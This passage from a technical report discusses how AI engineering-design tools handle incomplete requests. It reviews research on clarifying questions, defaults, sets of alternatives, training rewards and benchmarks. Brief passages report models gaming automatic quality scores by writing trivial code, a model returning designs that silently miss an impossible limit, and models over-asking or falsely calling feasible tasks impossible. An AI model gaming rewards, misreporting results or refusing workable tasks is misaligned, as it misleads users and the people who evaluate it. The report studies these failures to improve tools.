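The middle and high designs have the highest individual values but make the worst pair. The best pair is low and high. It leaves out the middle design, which is the best on its own, because neither kind of user would choose it when both extremes are available. Building the set one design at a time also misses the best pair, because it starts with the middle design and then adds the low one, for a value of 9.1. Viappiani and Boutilier do prove that, for pairs, this method always achieves at least 75% of the best possible value if users choose without error.

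The last row illustrates their main theorem, first published in 2010. Among all sets of a given size, the set that maximizes the expected value of the user's pick is also the most informative one to ask the user to choose from. A tool can therefore use the same set to offer options and to gather information. The theorem assumes that the tool has probabilities for what the user might value, that the user always picks their best option, and that the tool looks only one question ahead. A parallel result uses worst-case regret and needs no probabilities.

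The proof improves any question by replacing each option with the design the tool would build if the user picked it. Suppose the options are the low and middle dividers. A user who picks the middle one must have a battery, so the tool would build the high-resistance divider. If the user picks the low one, the tool would build that. The new set is therefore the low and high dividers. In general, offering the new set is worth at least as much as asking about the old one, because every user can take the design the tool would have built for them, or a better one. Asking about any set is also worth at least as much as offering it, because the tool can always build the user's pick. If some question were better than the best offer, replacing its options would produce an offer better than the best one, which is impossible.

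### Compare or ask?

Showing the low and high dividers raises the expected value from 7.7 to 10.0, so the comparison is worthwhile only if reading and choosing takes the user less than 2.3 units of effort, where answering one question takes 1 unit.

A perfect answer to "Does it run on a battery?" would give the same gain of 2.3. If the user can answer that question, asking it is better than showing alternatives, because the answer takes one word and the user doesn't have to read a table. Alternatives are more useful when the user knows the situation but not the engineering quantity, or when the tool can detect that two designs differ a lot but can't identify which fact about the user would decide between them.

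What the tool should show also depends on who the possible users are. A third user might have a battery and a fairly fast signal, and prefer the middle divider to both extremes. If that user is likely enough, the tool should show all three dividers.

#### When the user picks the wrong one

Suppose users pick each wrong divider one time in ten, whatever the options are. Offering the low and high dividers is then worth 9.42, and adding the middle one lowers the value to 9.19. An extra option can lower the value because it gives users another way to choose wrongly. The theorem still holds under this kind of error, but for sets of up to a given size, because a smaller set may now be better.

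In a more realistic model, users often confuse designs of similar value but rarely confuse designs of very different value. The best offer may then be slightly worse than the best question. For example, if users confuse two designs that are one point apart about 27% of the time, the loss from mistakes is at most 0.28 points for any pair and 0.46 for any three. For the low and high dividers, it is only 0.05.

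This is reassuring only if users notice large differences. Someone who doesn't know what 76 microamps does to a small battery could easily choose the low-resistance divider and lose all 10 points.

### What people choose in practice

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested how well people choose among AI-generated engineering designs. They gave 29 drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students three tasks, such as choosing a drone to monitor wildfires while carrying at least 10 kg of equipment. The tasks had 2, 8 and 16 options. Participants saw the drones as interactive 3D pictures, as tables and charts of simulated performance, or as both.

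People were best at finding the top-scoring drone when they had only the numbers. Adding pictures generally made them less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant for hobbyists with 16 options. With pictures, people strongly favoured conventional, symmetrical drones, and most changed their choice when numbers replaced the pictures.

I would be a mistake to conclude that engineers should never see a picture.

 

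The top-scoring drone did best on a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, two measures of lift, and cost. A participant who preferred a symmetrical drone because it looked easier to repair would have counted as wrong, even though ease of repair is the kind of unstated dimension that a comparison should reveal. Accuracy also fell as the number of options grew, but the task changed with the number of options, and guessing is right half the time with two options and one time in 16 with sixteen.

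Careful selection of the options may matter less than the theory suggests. Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, put a car-design game online and recorded 808 sessions. Players could edit simple cars, which an evolutionary algorithm was also improving, and could look at earlier designs chosen either by MAP-Elites or at random. The car improved by 373% on average in sessions where players looked at these suggestions, compared with 197% in the others. But the sessions with suggestions also lasted more than twice as long, so those players may have been keener. Players selected more designs from the MAP-Elites lists than from the random one. However, neither the online sessions nor a laboratory study with 12 engineering students gave convincing evidence that MAP-Elites helped the design process more than random suggestions, though a mixture of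 the two seemed useful.

Showing alternatives doesn't help when they are all based on the same error in the specification. If the user enters the wrong load for a bracket, every version will be designed for that load. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes mechanical designers using Autodesk's Generative Design feature, which produces many versions of a part for the user to evaluate. First-time users often failed to get a feasible part, although they knew the task and the software in general. Some misjudged the results, but others had specified the loads, obstacles or materials badly.

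Examples also narrow people's thinking, an effect that researchers call design fixation. *Inkspire* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used an image generator to design a chatbot's avatar had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people who used an image search or worked unaided. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that when entrants in design contests can see the leading entries, average quality rises and originality falls. That trade-off may suit a voltage divider, where few people want originality, but it is worse early in a project, when a user who sees three dividers may never ask whether a different kind of circuit would be better.

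### Getting designs that really differ

A language model asked for three designs may produce the same one three times. Sun (2025) argues in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that generative models show design fixation, as human designers do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests, and that different models often give very similar answers.

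The problem may be easier to fix than that paper suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but they also contained many other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 37 comparisons identified, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. This suggests that a design tool should ask for several different designs in one response instead of repeating the same request, though the finding may not apply to circuits. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and any developer can change a prompt without retraining the model.

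Similar wording is a poor test of whether two designs are duplicates. *Artificial Hivemind* used a similarity threshold as a sign of convergence, but between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above it. Two dividers could behave very differently even if their descriptions differ by a single zero. A tool should simulate the candidates and compare their measured properties before dropping any as duplicates.

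### What to display

Two or three designs are usually enough. The tool should label them by the property that separates them, in terms the user cares about, and take the values from a calculation or simulation. For the divider, the display might look like this:

| | 27 kΩ and 39 kΩ | 270 kΩ and 390 kΩ |
|---|---|---|
| Life of a 220 mAh battery if the signal stays high | 4 months | 3 years |
| Shift in the input from 1 microamp of interference | 16 millivolts | 160 millivolts |
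| Best for | Mains power, or wiring near motors | Battery power |

The table leaves out speed because both dividers are fast enough for a 115,200-bit-per-second serial link. Vendrov and colleagues note that people find it easier to compare options on a few attributes than on all of them.

The tool should also recommend one design and give the reason, such as "Use 27 kΩ and 39 kΩ unless the device runs on a battery." A recommendation may discourage some users from thinking about the alternative, but users who can't judge between the designs would otherwise have to guess.

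The user needs a way to reject every option. Someone who answers "neither, the sensor stays on when the microcontroller is off" has told the tool about a hazard nobody had listed, and the tool can add that requirement and search again.

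## How can models be trained in each behaviour?

Language models mostly learn by answering questions, so they get little practice at deciding whether to ask one first. Developers can add that practice through fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and behaviour that earns a high reward becomes more common. Researchers have tested these methods much more thoroughly for asking questions than for choosing defaults or showing alternatives.

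*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attempts to train models to ask clarifying questions. One ranked questions about posts on the Stack Exchange websites by how informative the likely answers would be. STaR-GATE, from 2024, had a model question simulated users, then trained it on the conversations that made an ideal answer most likely. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the next turns of a conversation with users who meant different things by the same request, and trained a model to prefer the question that best recovered each user's meaning.

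Many newer methods create training data by starting with a complete specification and hiding part of it. The model is trained to recover the missing part, so the trainer always knows what a good question would have uncovered.

### Imitating good questions

*Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies this approach to mechanical parts. Its system, ProCAD, uses two fine-tuned models. A clarifier checks the user's description and asks questions, and a coder turns the result into a program in CadQuery, a Python-based language for drawing parts.

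The training data began as CadQuery programs for existing parts. GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each part from its program and four pictures. GPT-5-mini then tried to rebuild the part from the text alone, to check that the description was complete. Human experts took over after three failures. This produced about 10,000 complete descriptions.

GPT-5-mini then introduced flaws into some of the descriptions by removing a dimension or giving one feature two conflicting values. Yuan and colleagues kept a flawed description only if it made the finished part's geometric error at least ten times larger. Each of these examples also included the questions to ask, the user's answers and the corrected description. Together with a similar number of unaltered descriptions, they made 6,063 training samples. The clarifier learned to write the questions, to write the corrected description once it had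 the answers, and to leave complete descriptions unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues state the system's objective as a reward:

R = −CD − λC

CD is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the surface of the finished part is from the intended one. C is the burden of the conversation, such as the number of rounds, and λ is the weight given to it. But the clarifier was trained to imitate the stored examples, not to maximise this reward, so its training never tested whether its own questions improved a part.

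Imitation still worked well. The table compares ProCAD with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that could also ask questions, on 2,469 test descriptions. The distances are multiplied by 1,000.

| Clarifier | Coder | Mean Chamfer distance | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3.10 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD | Claude | 0.85 | 4.0% |
| Claude | ProCAD | 2.69 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.9% |

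Replacing Claude as both clarifier and coder reduced the mean distance by 79.9%. Replacing the clarifier accounted for most of that improvement, while replacing the coder did more to prevent invalid outputs. The median distance hardly changed, from 0.09 to 0.08, so the training mainly prevented a small number of very bad parts.

Yuan and colleagues assume that users answer every clear question correctly, which makes a second round of questions pointless. The clarifier therefore asks everything in one message and accepts the reply. It has no training examples of objecting to a wrong answer, such as a hole that is wider than its plate. The data could include wrong answers and "I don't know", with a further question or a stated default as the right response.

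The training data also determine what kind of question the model learns to ask. ProCAD hides dimensions, so its clarifier asks for dimensions. If a developer hid resistor values in finished voltage dividers, the model would learn to ask "What is the value of the upper resistor?", which is what the user wanted the tool to work out. To get questions about batteries and data rates, the developer would have to start with descriptions of the user's situation and hide parts of them.

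### Asking more and succeeding less

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for programming, with a less encouraging result. Google's Gemini rewrote 10,000 programming problems to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and wrote questions to go with them. This gave nearly 30,000 examples for fine-tuning the model DeepSeek Coder.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
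|---|---|---|
| Asked about an unclear problem | 24.1% | 63.6% |
| Asked a good question | 21.3% | 51.9% |
| Solved an unclear problem, after any clarification | 42.0% | 29.4% |
| Solved a complete problem | 73.6% | 74.9% |

The model could still write programs from complete problems, so it had not lost the ability to code. The drop probably occurred because the examples of unclear problems ended with a clarifying question and never showed how to turn the answer into a program. ProCAD's examples include that step.

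The trained model may also have requested clarification when it didn't need to. On contradictory problems, the original model almost never requested it and still solved 67.1%, while the trained model did so about half the time and solved 35.9%. On incomplete problems, where guessing is harder, both models solved about 32%.

### Rewarding questions that matter

A reward can encourage the model to ask only useful questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask users about software issues before a separate agent tried to fix them. They first measured which kinds of missing information were most closely linked to failure. Missing information about the error, such as an error message, had the strongest link, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds reliably.

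CLARITI's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- The question must not ask for something the issue already contains.
- It must be specific to this issue and differ from the model's other questions.
- The user must be able to answer it.
- It should concern a kind of information that matters to the task.

The order matters because a set of questions that fails one part gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, the model could earn points for answerability by asking the user to repeat what the issue already says.

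The table shows the results on 250 issues with details removed. A simulated user answered from the complete text.

| Questions from | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
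| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It put 26.4% of its questions towards information about the error, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

The role of answerability is less clear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the complete issue contains the answer, but a real user may know more than they wrote or have forgotten some of it. By this measure, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable. Removing the answerability reward lowered that share by only three percentage points, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop in resolved issues.

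CLARITI was trained with a substitute reward because rewarding resolved issues directly would have required a long run by the coding agent for every training attempt. A simulator can test a divider in a fraction of a second, so circuit design tools may not need a substitute. A developer could reward each question by how much the answer reduced the design's regret.

### Rewarding information

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question if its answer makes the user's true goal seem more likely to the model:

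reward = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

G is a written statement of the goal, L is its length, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing and negative if the exchange makes the true goal seem less likely, which discourages needless questions.

Like any measure that counts information without considering its use, this reward can favour questions whose answers don't matter to the design. Suppose the stored goal says whether the device containing the divider runs on a battery, which has a 30% chance, and whether its sensor measures temperature or humidity, which are equally likely. Ignoring the division by L, a perfect answer about the battery earns 0.61 on average and one about the sensor type earns 0.69. The model would learn to ask about the sensor type first, although only the battery affects the resistors.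 A developer can avoid this by including only facts that affect the design in the stored goal.

*CLAIM* (2026) uses a related measure to build training data without needing the true goal. It groups a model's answers by meaning and selects the question that most reduces uncertainty about which group is right. But if the answers all agree at the start, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so this method would miss the cases of semantic collapse described earlier.

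### Training for users with limited patience

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask questions about the pictures users wanted from an image generator. They split detailed picture descriptions into separate facts, hid up to 15 of them, and rewarded the assistant for the share of hidden facts that appeared in its final description. When the assistant could ask one question per hidden fact, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when it could not ask anything, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

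They also trained a version with a simulated user who could stop answering at any time, which in theory should teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. This version recovered 65.9% of the hidden facts from impatient users, less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

The researchers then tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture they could see. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 for the original, finished each round about a minute and a half sooner, and produced pictures slightly closer to the target. However, its questions were about 21 words longer and took more effort to read. Everyone also had the answers in front of them, unlike an engineer at the start of a project.

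### Common failures

Some models ask too many questions. In an experiment by Deng and colleagues, a small untrained model asked 4.2 questions per customer-service task, and the agent it was helping succeeded slightly less often than with no questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's average success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without questions. When the researchers forced the model to ask more, success peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell, probably because irrelevant answers distracted the agent.

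Training can also make a model stop too soon. When the picture assistant could decide when to stop, it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it had to ask one question per hidden fact. Its training had always fixed the number of questions, so it had not been trained to decide when to stop.

A model may learn to ask questions that work only on the simulated user. If that user reveals the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", training does not push the model to ask better questions. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions.

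The wording of simulated requests can cause a similar problem. When Yuan and colleagues had people write vague descriptions of 100 parts and answer ProCAD's questions, its score for asking the right questions without extra ones fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Its mean distance was still far lower than with Claude as the clarifier (1.28 compared with 9.72), but 12.2% of outputs were invalid in both cases. Using a different model to simulate the answers had hardly affected ProCAD, so the difficulty may come from how people leave things out.

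Some training doesn't transfer to a new field. Deng and colleagues trained their models on retail tasks and also tested them on airline bookings. With a reward based on another model's opinion of each question, success rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks but fell from 14.3% to 8.0% on airline tasks. The information reward also raised retail success to 18.3%, and it raised airline success to 17.3%. The exact airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks. Still, a model trained to ask about brackets may well ask poor questions about circuits.

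### Hidden checks for better defaults

To train a model to choose good defaults, a developer can give it an incomplete specification and test its design against requirements it hasn't seen. One possible reward is:

reward = w × h − 0.1e

Here w is 1 if the design meets every stated requirement and 0 if it doesn't, h is the share of hidden checks it passes, and e is the number of features that serve no stated or hidden requirement.

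For the divider, the hidden checks could require a high signal to reach 2.31 V when the supply is 10% low and to stay below 3.6 V when the supply is 10% high. A ratio of 0.591 passes both and scores 1, while a ratio of 0.50 fails the first and scores 0.5. A circuit that always holds the input at 3 V would pass both checks but ignore the sensor, so w makes its score 0. *PRECEPT* (2026), a method for making coding agents write more secure programs, similarly counts security only when the code works, because a program that rejects every input passes the security tests.

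The proposed penalty for extra features would give a good divider with an unrequested filter and status light a score of 0.8. The penalty should discourage the over-design that caution can cause, but it will also discourage sensible protection unless someone first writes a thorough set of hidden requirements.

Training on an average reward doesn't necessarily produce conservative defaults either. If 5% of the simulated users have batteries, the low-resistance divider from the earlier loss table has the best average, despite doing badly for those users. To train for caution, a developer could test each design against several hidden specifications and penalise it for its largest regret, which would favour the middle divider.

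Researchers have tested rewards for unstated quality mainly in software. For example, *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a code-quality score to reinforcement learning and used a model trained without that score as a control. But Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies on improving generated code and found that models exploit a single automatic quality score. Some models trained by reinforcement learning learned to write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve.

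Kadam also compared training with the simpler approach of generating several programs and keeping the one that an automatic checker ranks highest. With the same number of model calls, fine-tuning did better only on the number of issues the checkers themselves counted. In a wider comparison of 66 techniques, including many that involve no training, only one clearly beat the simpler approach on its main target, about as many as chance would produce. A company that wants better default dividers should therefore first try generating several and simulating them all. Training is worth considering if it gives equally good results in one attempt.

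### Rewarding a set of alternatives

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat its most successful answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) instead trained a model to write several different answers in one response and rewarded it for the number that were correct. When only one answer can be correct, this is the same as scoring the set by its best answer.

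The table shows scores for the number of correct answers in each set, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Trained on single answers, sampled repeatedly | Trained on single answers, prompted for several | Trained to give several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Short programs | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

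Prompting for several answers, without training, gave part of the improvement on the first two tasks. In medical diagnosis, training also lowered the accuracy of the first answer from 50% to 42%, which would matter for a design tool that recommends one of its alternatives. The programs are weaker evidence of variety, because Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their structure differed, even if they did the same thing.

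These experiments scored answers against known correct ones, but the right divider depends on the user. A developer could instead sample several users with different needs, let each pick the best design in the set, and use the average value of their picks as the reward. This is a proposal based on the theory of recommendation sets described earlier.

The choice of reward affects which designs a model learns to offer. In the earlier example, adding up each design's expected value would favour the middle and high dividers, which are the worst pair to offer. Rewarding a set for the best design it contains for each user would favour the low and high dividers instead.

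The trainer also has to decide how much credit to give each design. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every member of a set the same reward. *SPIRAL* (2026) gives each member the average result of the sets that contain it. For pairs of dividers, that average is 9.55 for the low one, 9.30 for the high one and 8.85 for the middle one. Training would therefore make the middle divider less common in sets, even though it is the best choice when the tool can show only one.

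### One reward for all three responses

A model trained only to ask will tend to ask even when a default or a short table would be better. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to choose between answering directly, answering several interpretations of the request at once and asking a question. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer minus one penalty for each question and another for each word. The prompt specifies both penalties, so a company can change them without retraining the model.

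The same reward would work for the divider. Suppose a guess is worth 7.7, as before, and either a question or a comparison of the low and high dividers leads to a design worth 10. The comparison adds 60 words.

| Price per question | Price per word | Guess | Ask | Show alternatives | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 7.0 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 | Show alternatives |
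| 3 | 0.05 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Guess |

Lucky guesses could spoil this training, because a model that guesses will sometimes get a perfect score and avoid the penalty for asking a question. Berant and colleagues therefore averaged the reward for each course of action over all the interpretations of a request, and trained the model on examples of the course of action with the highest average.

On general-knowledge questions, some of them ambiguous, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and 18% when the penalty was high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the penalties in its prompt but no special training, asked more often as the penalty rose. The trained model's individual decisions were less reliable than its overall rates suggest. When a change in the penalty should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change only 45%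 of the time.

The experiments covered question answering and allowed at most one question per conversation. In engineering, the accuracy term would have to include failures that appear late, such as a drained battery, or the model would learn to guess too often.

### Learning one user's preferences

A model could ask fewer questions if it learned from a user's earlier projects. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* provides 600 coding sessions, half of them reserved for testing, in which the same users repeatedly leave out the same kinds of detail. The filter mentioned earlier works while the model is in use and doesn't retrain it. A developer could also train a model on such sessions by rewarding correct results and penalising questions about things the user has already settled.

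The model would have to learn how much weight to give a user's history. Suppose a user has built five battery-powered devices in a row, and 30% of all users build them. If the tool gives the general figure as much weight as two past devices, it will estimate an 80% chance that the next device has a battery. Given the earlier losses, it should then build the high-resistance divider without asking. If it gives the general figure as much weight as ten past devices, the estimate is 53% and it should still ask. Training data should include users whose needs change, so the model also learns when an old answer no longer applies.

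## How can each behaviour be tested?

Most design benchmarks compare a tool's result with one answer, so they don't measure whether the tool recognised a gap or just guessed well. Testers can check this by hiding parts of a complete specification, as developers do to create training data, and keeping the complete version as a control. A tool that fails the control can't do the task even with a complete specification, so its failures on the incomplete versions are weak evidence of how it handles gaps. The control also identifies tools that ask questions when nothing is missing.

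The tester should set the scoring rule before running any tool. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept whichever interpretation their favourite tool produced. It also helps to vary how much harm a wrong guess would do, as UnderSpecBench did.

### Checking that a missing detail matters

Removing a detail proves nothing if every tool can guess it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, developed a way to check this in February 2026. They took tasks from three benchmarks that cover office work, the use of software tools and code repair, and mostly kept tasks that agents could already do. A language model split each request into pieces and gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the right one:

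priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

For a divider on a serial link, the data rate might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the highest priority, 1. The supply tolerance might score 0.5 on both because a well-centred ratio works for most tolerances, which gives it a priority of 0.25.

The model then deletes the piece or replaces it with something vague or generic. One office task asked for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue. The altered versions asked for a new background colour, "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". Vague wording did more harm than deletion. On 233 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% after deletion and 19.2% after vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice.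 A request for "low current" could therefore mislead a design tool more than a request that doesn't mention current.

The scores are only predictions, so agents then attempt each altered task several times. If they always fail, the missing detail is "outcome-critical". If their results vary, it is "divergent", and if they always succeed, it is "benign". The final set has 285 altered tasks of all three kinds. The table shows the percentage that agents completed at least once in three attempts, averaged over the models tested.

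| Benchmark | Complete request | Detail removed | Detail removed, agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91 | 73 | 79 |

Letting agents ask questions recovered more than half of the loss on tool-use tasks, but only about a fifth on office work. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more questions each time.

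The way a tool's instructions describe the user can also affect how many questions it asks. Sonnet asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was sitting and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. A tester should therefore give every tool the same description of the user.

Pu and colleagues discard an altered request if every agent gives the same answer and that answer satisfies the new wording, because the request has become a different, valid task, as when a search for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a search for all users. But a voltage divider request that no longer mentions the battery could also meet both conditions. Every tool might build the same low-resistance divider, which satisfies the request as written but drains the battery in four months. A design test should keep such cases, because they are where the unstated dimension causes harm.

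### Scoring the questions

Final success doesn't show how much work the user had to do. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, the benchmark of ambiguous programming problems mentioned earlier, also measure what share of the missing technical details an agent recovers and how many turns of conversation it needs. One score combines the two:

score = (1/n) Σ 1/log₂(t + 1)

Here n is the number of missing details, the sum is over the details the agent recovered, and t is the turn in which it recovered each one. A detail is worth 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered about 64% of the details, but Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.37 and Qwen3-Coder 0.46 because Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns on average and Qwen3-Coder took 1.6. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about one missing detail and identify the next only after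 it got an answer.

This score does not penalise a tool for asking questions. A tool that sent twenty questions in its first message would get full marks if they covered every missing detail.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, charge for wrong answers and needless questions together. In their benchmark, a model talks to a simulated user whose request has several possible meanings. The model's reward is 1 for settling on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for every token (roughly, every word) it writes, minus penalties for events such as irrelevant or repeated questions. Its regret is the reward of a reference policy, which plans its questions with knowledge of the possible meanings, minus the model's own reward. They also report a normalised version:

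normalised regret = regret / (reference reward − best reward without asking)

A value of 0 means the model did as well as the reference, and 1 means it might as well have answered immediately.

In the earlier divider example, with a 30% chance of a battery, the reference policy asks about it and loses 1 for the question, while the best guess loses 2.3. Questions can therefore reduce the loss by at most 1.3. A tool that asks about both the battery and the type of sensor loses 2, so its regret is 1 and its normalised regret is 0.77. A tool that silently builds the low-resistance divider loses 3, for a normalised regret of 1.54. If the chance of a battery is only 5%, the reference policy doesn't ask, and asking has a regret of 0.5. Normalised regret can't be calculated in that case, because questions can't reduce the loss.

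Two models with nearly the same success rate can differ widely on this measure. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 73.2%, but their average rewards were −4.24 and 0.61. K2-Think asked questions over about four turns, compared with DeepSeek's one, and most of its loss came from the penalty for the text it wrote. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of that penalty, and Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Their reward also treats all wrong answers alike. A design test can improve on this by simulating the design and measuring how bad it is for that user.

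### Testing defaults

To test defaults, the tester checks for qualities the request never mentions. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) does this for everyday phone tasks. In one kind of scenario, a user wants old documents deleted to free up space, and the agent should work out that this doesn't include active projects or files with no backup. A language model simulates the phone, following hidden rules about what each action does. The agent passes only if it meets every item on a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as checking the backup before deleting anything.

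Two experts other than the scenario's author had to agree that each hidden requirement was discoverable and that most users would share it. Without this check, the test would measure how well a tool guesses the author's tastes. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, this score doesn't estimate how often agents fail in daily use.

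*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for software and research tasks. In its running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The project's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements that the agent could discover from the project, and the request covers at most two of them. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these requests than with the full specification.

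Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first request left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. It would have had to ask about the rest or offer a choice of designs. A test made up only of discoverable requirements therefore covers about half of the useful requirements that users add later.

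For circuits, the hidden supply checks described under training would also work as a test, as long as nobody has trained the tool on them. The tester could instead leave a coin cell in the parts list and see whether the tool accounts for it.

Some existing benchmarks could add such checks with little extra work. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can port analog circuits, that is, move a working design to a different manufacturing process. Each feasible task has a reference design that works at five process corners, but the benchmark simulates the models' designs only at the typical one. Simulating the models' designs at all five would test robustness fairly, because the reference designs show that a robust solution exists.

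### Testing impossible requests

A test should include requests that no design can satisfy, because without them a tool that always delivers something will look helpful. The fourth tier of AnalogPortBench, published in October 2026, has four such tasks. In one, the circuit's two current sources can stay matched over at most 1.05 V of output, but the task requires 1.06 V. The right response is to declare the task infeasible, give the smallest change that would make it feasible, and still supply the best available circuit.

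Each model attempted the four tasks three times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows some of the results and how often each model wrongly called a feasible task impossible.

| Model and reasoning effort | Impossible tasks recognised, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 9 | 20 |
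| GPT-6-luna, low | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, medium | 2 | 0 |

Both columns are needed because a tool that called everything impossible would score perfectly in the first. GPT-6.1-sol was one of the two best models at porting circuits, but it usually returned a design that missed the impossible limit, without reporting the miss. The benchmark's instructions to every model stated that "infeasible" was an allowed answer. Real users rarely mention this, so these figures may overstate how well the models would do in practice.

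For the divider, the tester could use a less obvious version of the earlier impossible request, with a limit of 1 microamp and a time constant of at most 9 microseconds, when the lowest possible is about 10.1. A matching request for 13 microseconds is feasible, so it tests whether the tool wrongly calls a request impossible. The smallest relaxation isn't always the most useful. Reaching 10.1 microseconds takes a ratio of 0.72, which puts the input right at its damage limit. A better reply would offer 12.1 microseconds at the safer ratio of 0.591.

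### Testing alternatives

The reward proposed earlier for training can also be used to test a set of alternatives. Several hidden users each pick a design from the set, and the score is the average value of their picks. Padding the set with a second copy of the same divider doesn't raise the score.

The differences the tool states must also be true. The simplest test is to let the hidden users choose from the tool's own labels, then score the designs they receive. If the tool swaps the stated battery lives of the low- and high-resistance dividers, for example, every user picks the wrong one, and the score falls from 10 to 4.2 with the earlier values. The tester should also check each stated figure separately by simulation, because a wrong number may not change any choice in the test but could still mislead a real user.

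### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can mark a reasonable design as wrong because the benchmark's author had something else in mind, as in the VerilogEval task that omitted the initial register values. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in several benchmarks of digital circuit design. They found missing initial values and descriptions that didn't say whether a reset should take effect immediately or wait for the next clock tick. One model wrote the correct logic but failed only because it named its circuit "TopLevel" instead of "TopModule", a name the description never gave.

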